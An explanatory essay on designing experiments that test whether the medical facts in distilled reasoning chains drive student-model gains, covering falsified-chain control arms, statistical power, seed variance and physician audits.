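In *Reasoning or Knowledge*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide half of what a validation study in medicine would need. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of medical reasoning chains, after removing known overlaps with the test questions. The table shows average accuracy in per cent across 11 tests.

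| Training set | Answers only | With chains | Student gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| m23k | 47.8 | 56.1 | +8.3 |
| medical-o1 | 50.7 | 51.9 | +1.2 |
| MedReason | 51.6 | 50.4 | −1.2 |

Two distillation tests ranked the MedReason and medical-o1 chains in opposite orders. The medical-o1 set contains the chains used to train HuatuoGPT-o1. In the MedReason paper, a Llama student of the same size did 1.3 points better with the MedReason chains than with the medical-o1 chains. Here it did 1.5 points worse. The two studies used different tests and training procedures, and the overlap with test questions may have favoured MedReason in the MedReason paper.

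To complete the comparison, physicians would have to rate a sample of reasoning chains from each set without knowing the student models' scores. Even then, three sources would be too few, because two unrelated rankings of three items have a one in six chance of being identical. A study would need about 29 sources to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

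## How should a distillation test be designed so that its result bears on validity?

Few research groups could compare 29 sources of reasoning chains, but a group with a single set can find out how much of its student's gain depends on the medical facts in the chains. It can train a second student on a copy whose medical facts have been replaced with false ones and measure how much worse that student does.

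### Four versions of the training set

Suppose the group has 10,000 medical questions, an answer key, and a new method for writing reasoning chains. It builds four training sets, or arms, from the same questions.

| Arm | What the student trains on |
|---|---|
| Answers only | The question and the right answer |
| Plain chains | A chain from the same language model, written without the new method |
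| Tested chains | A chain written with the new method |
| Falsified chains | The tested chain with its medical facts made false |

The group runs the language model on every question with and without the new method, hiding the answer key both times. It keeps only the questions the model answers correctly both times, because filtering each set separately would leave the arms with different questions. Each of the three arms that use chains then gets one chain per remaining question. For Med-CoReasoner, the plain chains would be GPT-5-mini's ordinary reasoning.

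An editing model writes the falsified chains. It marks each general medical claim in a tested chain and changes as few words as possible to make the claim false. For example, it might change "ferritin falls as iron runs out" to "ferritin rises as iron runs out", or assign a diabetes drug to the wrong class. It keeps the patient's details, the order of the steps, the length and the final answer the same.

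The false claims have to be consistent across the set. If ferritin rises in half of the chains and falls in the other half, the errors partly cancel out, as the random digits in the maths experiment probably did. The editing model may also introduce its own style, so it should reword the matching phrases in the tested chains, without changing their meaning, so that both sets share that style. A physician should then read a sample of the edits, because some reversed claims turn out to be true, such as the claim that ferritin rises during inflammation.

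Without the answers-only arm, the group can't tell whether the chains helped at all. Wu, Yu and Rus (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Development-Tuned Representation Sensitivity for Medical QA Data Selection*, trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model on sets of 128 questions with explanations attached. Its average accuracy on five medical tests rose from 42.4% before training to 53.4% after training on the best set. They had no answers-only arm, so training on the answers alone might have produced the same 11-point gain, and they acknowledge that their experiments can't show that the explanations helped.

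### What each comparison isolates

In an invented example, the students score 70% with answers only, 74% with falsified chains, 75% with plain chains and 76% with tested chains.

| Comparison | Difference in points | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Tested chains against answers only | 6 | Everything the chains add, including practice in working step by step |
| Falsified chains against answers only | 4 | What the chains add even when their medical facts are false |
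| Tested chains against plain chains | 1 | The new method, compared with the same model without it |
| Tested chains against falsified chains | 2 | The truth of the medical facts |

Only 2 points of the 6-point gain that a typical paper would report depend on the facts being true. The other 4 come from features that the tested and falsified chains share, such as length, vocabulary and going through the options. The 1-point advantage over plain chains is weak evidence about validity, because the new method might produce better facts or just longer text.

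The weakest point in the argument for the distillation test was how often unsound chains also produce a gain. The falsified arm measures this for one student, one set of questions and one style of chain. In the example, false chains also produce a gain over answers alone, so that gain is poor evidence that a chain's facts are true. The difference between the tested and falsified arms is better evidence because it depends on how many of the tested chains' claims were true. If most of those claims had already been false, replacing them with other false claims would have done little to lower the student's performance.

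Even so, the difference does not measure how many claims are true, because it combines the benefit of learning true facts with the harm of learning false ones. It is also too coarse to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of zero, though it can separate mostly true chains from mostly false ones. If falsifying every claim lowers the student's score by 2 points, and the loss is proportional to the share of false claims, then a set with one false claim in ten would lower it by about 0.2 points, which no affordable experiment would detect.

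Falsifying a fact also weakens its support for the conclusion. For example, a reversed ferritin rule no longer fits the patient's result. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the two parts of validity, which are whether the statements are true and whether they support the conclusion. A fifth arm, in which some steps come from other questions, would test support without making any statement false.

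### Is a 2-point difference large enough to detect?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for comparing models on a test. If a student gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 76% on the 1,273 MedQA test questions has a standard error of 1.2 points. Two independent scores at that level would differ by chance by up to about 3.3 points in 95% of cases ($1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.2$), so a 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

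A paired analysis uses only the questions that one student gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up a share $d$ of the $n$ test questions, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy shrinks to about $1.96\sqrt{d/n}$.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. At 76% accuracy, this means that the two students' results differ on about 18% of the questions. Two training runs of one recipe in *zip2zip++* (2026) also differed on 18% of questions (240 of 1,319 maths questions). In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, majority voting before and after distillation gave different results on 16% of questions (199 of 1,273 from MedQA).

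If the share is 18%, the two students' results would differ on about 231 MedQA questions. The student trained on tested chains might be right on 128 of them and the other student on 103, a lead of 25 questions, or about 2 points. Chance alone can produce a lead of up to about 30 questions, or 2.3 points. Pairing therefore reduces the margin of error from 3.3 points to 2.3, but a 2-point difference could still be due to chance.

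**More questions.** For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$, the test needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, d}{\delta^2}$$

questions. With $d = 0.18$ and $\delta = 0.02$, that is about 3,500. With only the 1,273 MedQA questions, the chance of detecting the difference is about 39%.

The additional questions have to be independent of the first ones, so translating existing questions helps less than adding the same number of new ones. MGSM, for example, consists of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. When Miller grouped the ten versions of each problem, the standard error was almost twice as large as when he treated all 2,500 questions as independent.

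**Averaging several answers per question** removes some of the chance variation that arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. On the maths test MATH-500, Wang found that this source of error was usually more than twice as large as the error from the choice of questions. If medical questions behave the same way, eight answers per question would reduce the number of questions needed from 3,500 to about 1,060, fewer than MedQA has. If the two sources contribute equally, the number would fall to about 2,000. Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness setting instead, because this changes how the model behaves and can increase the variation that averaging can't remove.

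### Variation between training runs

These calculations treat the two students as fixed, but training is also partly random. A number called the seed determines the random starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the examples. If the group trains twice on the same chains with different seeds, it gets two different students.

The two runs in *zip2zip++* differed only in their seed but scored 67.8% and 66.0%. The paper advises against treating differences of less than about 2 points between single runs as real. The whole effect in the invented example is no larger than that.

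A paired test on the questions does not solve this problem. Wang also compared models that differed only in their training seed, and on one test found "significant" differences more often than expected by chance. The test correctly detected that the models were different, but the difference came from the seed rather than the data.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) show how large this variation can be in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. After weeks of comparing training sets for language models trained to reason in Greek, they repeated one LoRA recipe with three seeds and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This spread was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured from single runs, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. They calculated that reliably detecting a 3.2-point difference would have taken about 40 runs per arm, which was beyond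 their budget.

Other results from 2025 and 2026 range from almost no variation to a great deal:

- *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models on common language tasks with five seeds. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.3 points on the most stable task and 4.3 on the least stable.
- In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three training runs of one method scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500. Testing a single trained student repeatedly typically moved its score by only about 0.6 points, so error bars from repeated testing would have hidden nearly all of the variation.
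- In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a method that trains a model on its own majority answers changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three seeds.
- A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical tasks in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) varied by only about 0.4 points on its main open-ended score.

Fixing the seed doesn't reduce the variation between runs. In *AQLoRA* (2026), runs with the same seed varied as much as runs with different seeds, because the hardware doesn't do the calculations in exactly the same way each time.

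The next table gives the number of training runs each arm needs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. These numbers hold if scores from repeated runs follow a bell curve and the group estimates their spread from the same runs.

| Standard deviation between runs, in points | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 6 |
| 2.0 | 17 |
| 4.4 | 77 |

The group therefore has to measure how much its own results vary between runs before it can plan the experiment, and three runs give only a rough estimate. With three runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos could estimate only that the true standard deviation was probably between 2.3 and 27.7 points.

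Averaging over several tests can reduce the spread between runs. In the experiments of Wu, Yu and Rus, the standard deviation over three runs reached 6.0 points on a single test but was between 0.4 and 1.5 points for the average of all five. With a spread of about 1 point, six runs per arm would be enough to detect the 2-point difference, but detecting the 1-point difference between tested and plain chains would still take 17. Even under good conditions, three or four runs are too few to resolve small differences. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) compared clean solutions with bare answers as extra help during training and found an advantage of 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 1.7.

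Some of the variation comes from the format of the answers. In the worst of the three Greek runs, 41% of the responses lacked the required answer line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. The scoring rule can also reverse a result. The *zip2zip++* run that was 1.8 points behind under a lenient rule was 4.1 points ahead under a strict one. The group should choose its scoring rule before training and report how many responses gave no usable answer.

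The final analysis can use a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random thousands of times and recalculates the difference each time. Wu, Yu and Rus redrew both the questions and the training runs. Their preferred method led a simpler one by 0.7 points, but the bootstrap interval ran from −1.3 to 2.7, which includes zero. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) combined three seeds for each model in a similar way. All 15 of its trained models scored below the models they started from, and for the four Qwen models the interval excluded zero.

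### Choosing the students

The test should use more than one student, because a difference between the tested and falsified arms might appear with one student and not with another. Pruthi and colleagues defined the value of an explanation as an average over many possible students and training-set sizes, and approximated it with a small, varied selection. Some of their students had a different architecture from the teacher's, to rule out a student simply copying the teacher's weights.

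For a medical test, three students from different families would be a reasonable minimum. At least one should be unrelated to the teacher's family, so that hidden signals between related models can't explain its gain. The students should also start with different levels of medical knowledge, because a weaker student may benefit from facts that a stronger one has already learned. All should already follow instructions, which reduces the gain from merely learning to finish an answer.

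The group should report each student's result separately. If the difference is 4 points for one student and zero for another, the average of 2 points matches neither result.

### Choosing the test questions

The test questions must not overlap with the questions used to generate the reasoning chains, and researchers have to check this before training. Wu, Yu and Rus found that four test questions in one of their five datasets also appeared among the possible training questions. They removed the four from the scoring, but every training set they had drawn from that dataset already contained at least one of them. The student may also have seen the questions before distillation. The developers of the medical model in that study had used training questions from four of the five sources.

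Questions that require several steps of reasoning are more useful than questions that ask for a single fact, because a student can often recall a single fact regardless of what the chains contain. The most useful questions have answers that depend on a fact the group falsified, and an ordinary exam contains few such questions.

Such questions can make the test much more sensitive. If the whole 2-point difference comes from 127 of the 1,273 questions, the difference on those 127 is 20 points. Even if the students' results differ on 40% of them, the margin of error from the choice of questions is only about 11 points. Physicians should pick these questions before anyone sees the scores. The remaining questions, which are unrelated to the false facts, then serve as a check. If the falsified arm does just as badly on them, the editing probably damaged something else.

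Very small tests are unsuitable for the main comparison. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing the random seed used to generate the answers. Scores on competition tests of 30 and 40 questions varied so much that the paper recommends always averaging over several seeds.

Some tasks should require the student to write a diagnosis and a treatment plan instead of choosing an option. A grader can compare the response with a checklist written by a physician. The checklist should include deductions for false statements as well as marks for complete answers.

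### A small expert audit

The four arms measure how the facts affect a student's score, but not how many facts in the tested chains are wrong. To find that out, physicians need to read a random sample of the chains, ideally without knowing which method produced them. The sample should include plain chains, because a 1-point advantage for the new method would mean more if its chains also contained fewer errors than the plain ones.

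Researchers should audit the students' chains separately, blinded as the clinicians were in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained only on valid chains still wrote invalid ones for school-level maths problems, whose steps a program can check. Invalid chains accompanied 0.5% of the right answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23.

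Auditing the students also shows whether the falsification worked. Bhambri and colleagues checked their students' intermediate steps as well as the answers, and a medical test should do the same. If the student trained on falsified chains still writes that ferritin falls, it did not learn the false fact, and similar scores in the tested and falsified arms would not show whether false facts matter. If it repeats the false facts and still scores as well as the student in the tested arm, the exam is insensitive to them.

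### Reading the results

The table applies only when there are enough questions and training runs to distinguish a real difference from chance. "Equal" means the interval around the difference is narrow and close to zero. A wide interval that includes zero is inconclusive.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Tested chains beat falsified chains, and both beat answers only | True facts account for part of the gain. The rest comes from other features of the chains. |
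| Tested and falsified chains are equal, both beat answers only, and the audit finds few errors in the tested chains | The gain does not depend on the facts, so it is no evidence that they are true. The audit is the only evidence for that. |
| Tested and falsified chains are equal, and the audit finds many errors in the tested chains | The tested chains may have been too inaccurate for further false facts to matter, or the exam may be insensitive to them. |
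| Tested chains beat plain chains but not falsified chains | The new method improved something other than the facts, such as length, style or order. |
| Tested and plain chains are equal, and both beat falsified chains | The facts matter, but the new method adds nothing measurable to what the model already produced. |
| Plain chains beat answers only, but tested chains do not | The new method made the chains worse to learn from. The audit has to show whether false steps are the reason. |
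| No chains beat answers only | These chains do not help this student on this test. The result says little about their validity. |
| Falsified chains beat tested chains | The editing probably changed something besides the facts. The group should check the edits before drawing any conclusion. |
| Tested chains beat falsified chains for some students only | The effect of the facts depends on the student, and the result does not extend to students outside the test. |
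| Tested chains beat falsified chains, but the student's own step error rate rises | The teacher's facts helped the student to answer, but its written reasoning has become less reliable. |
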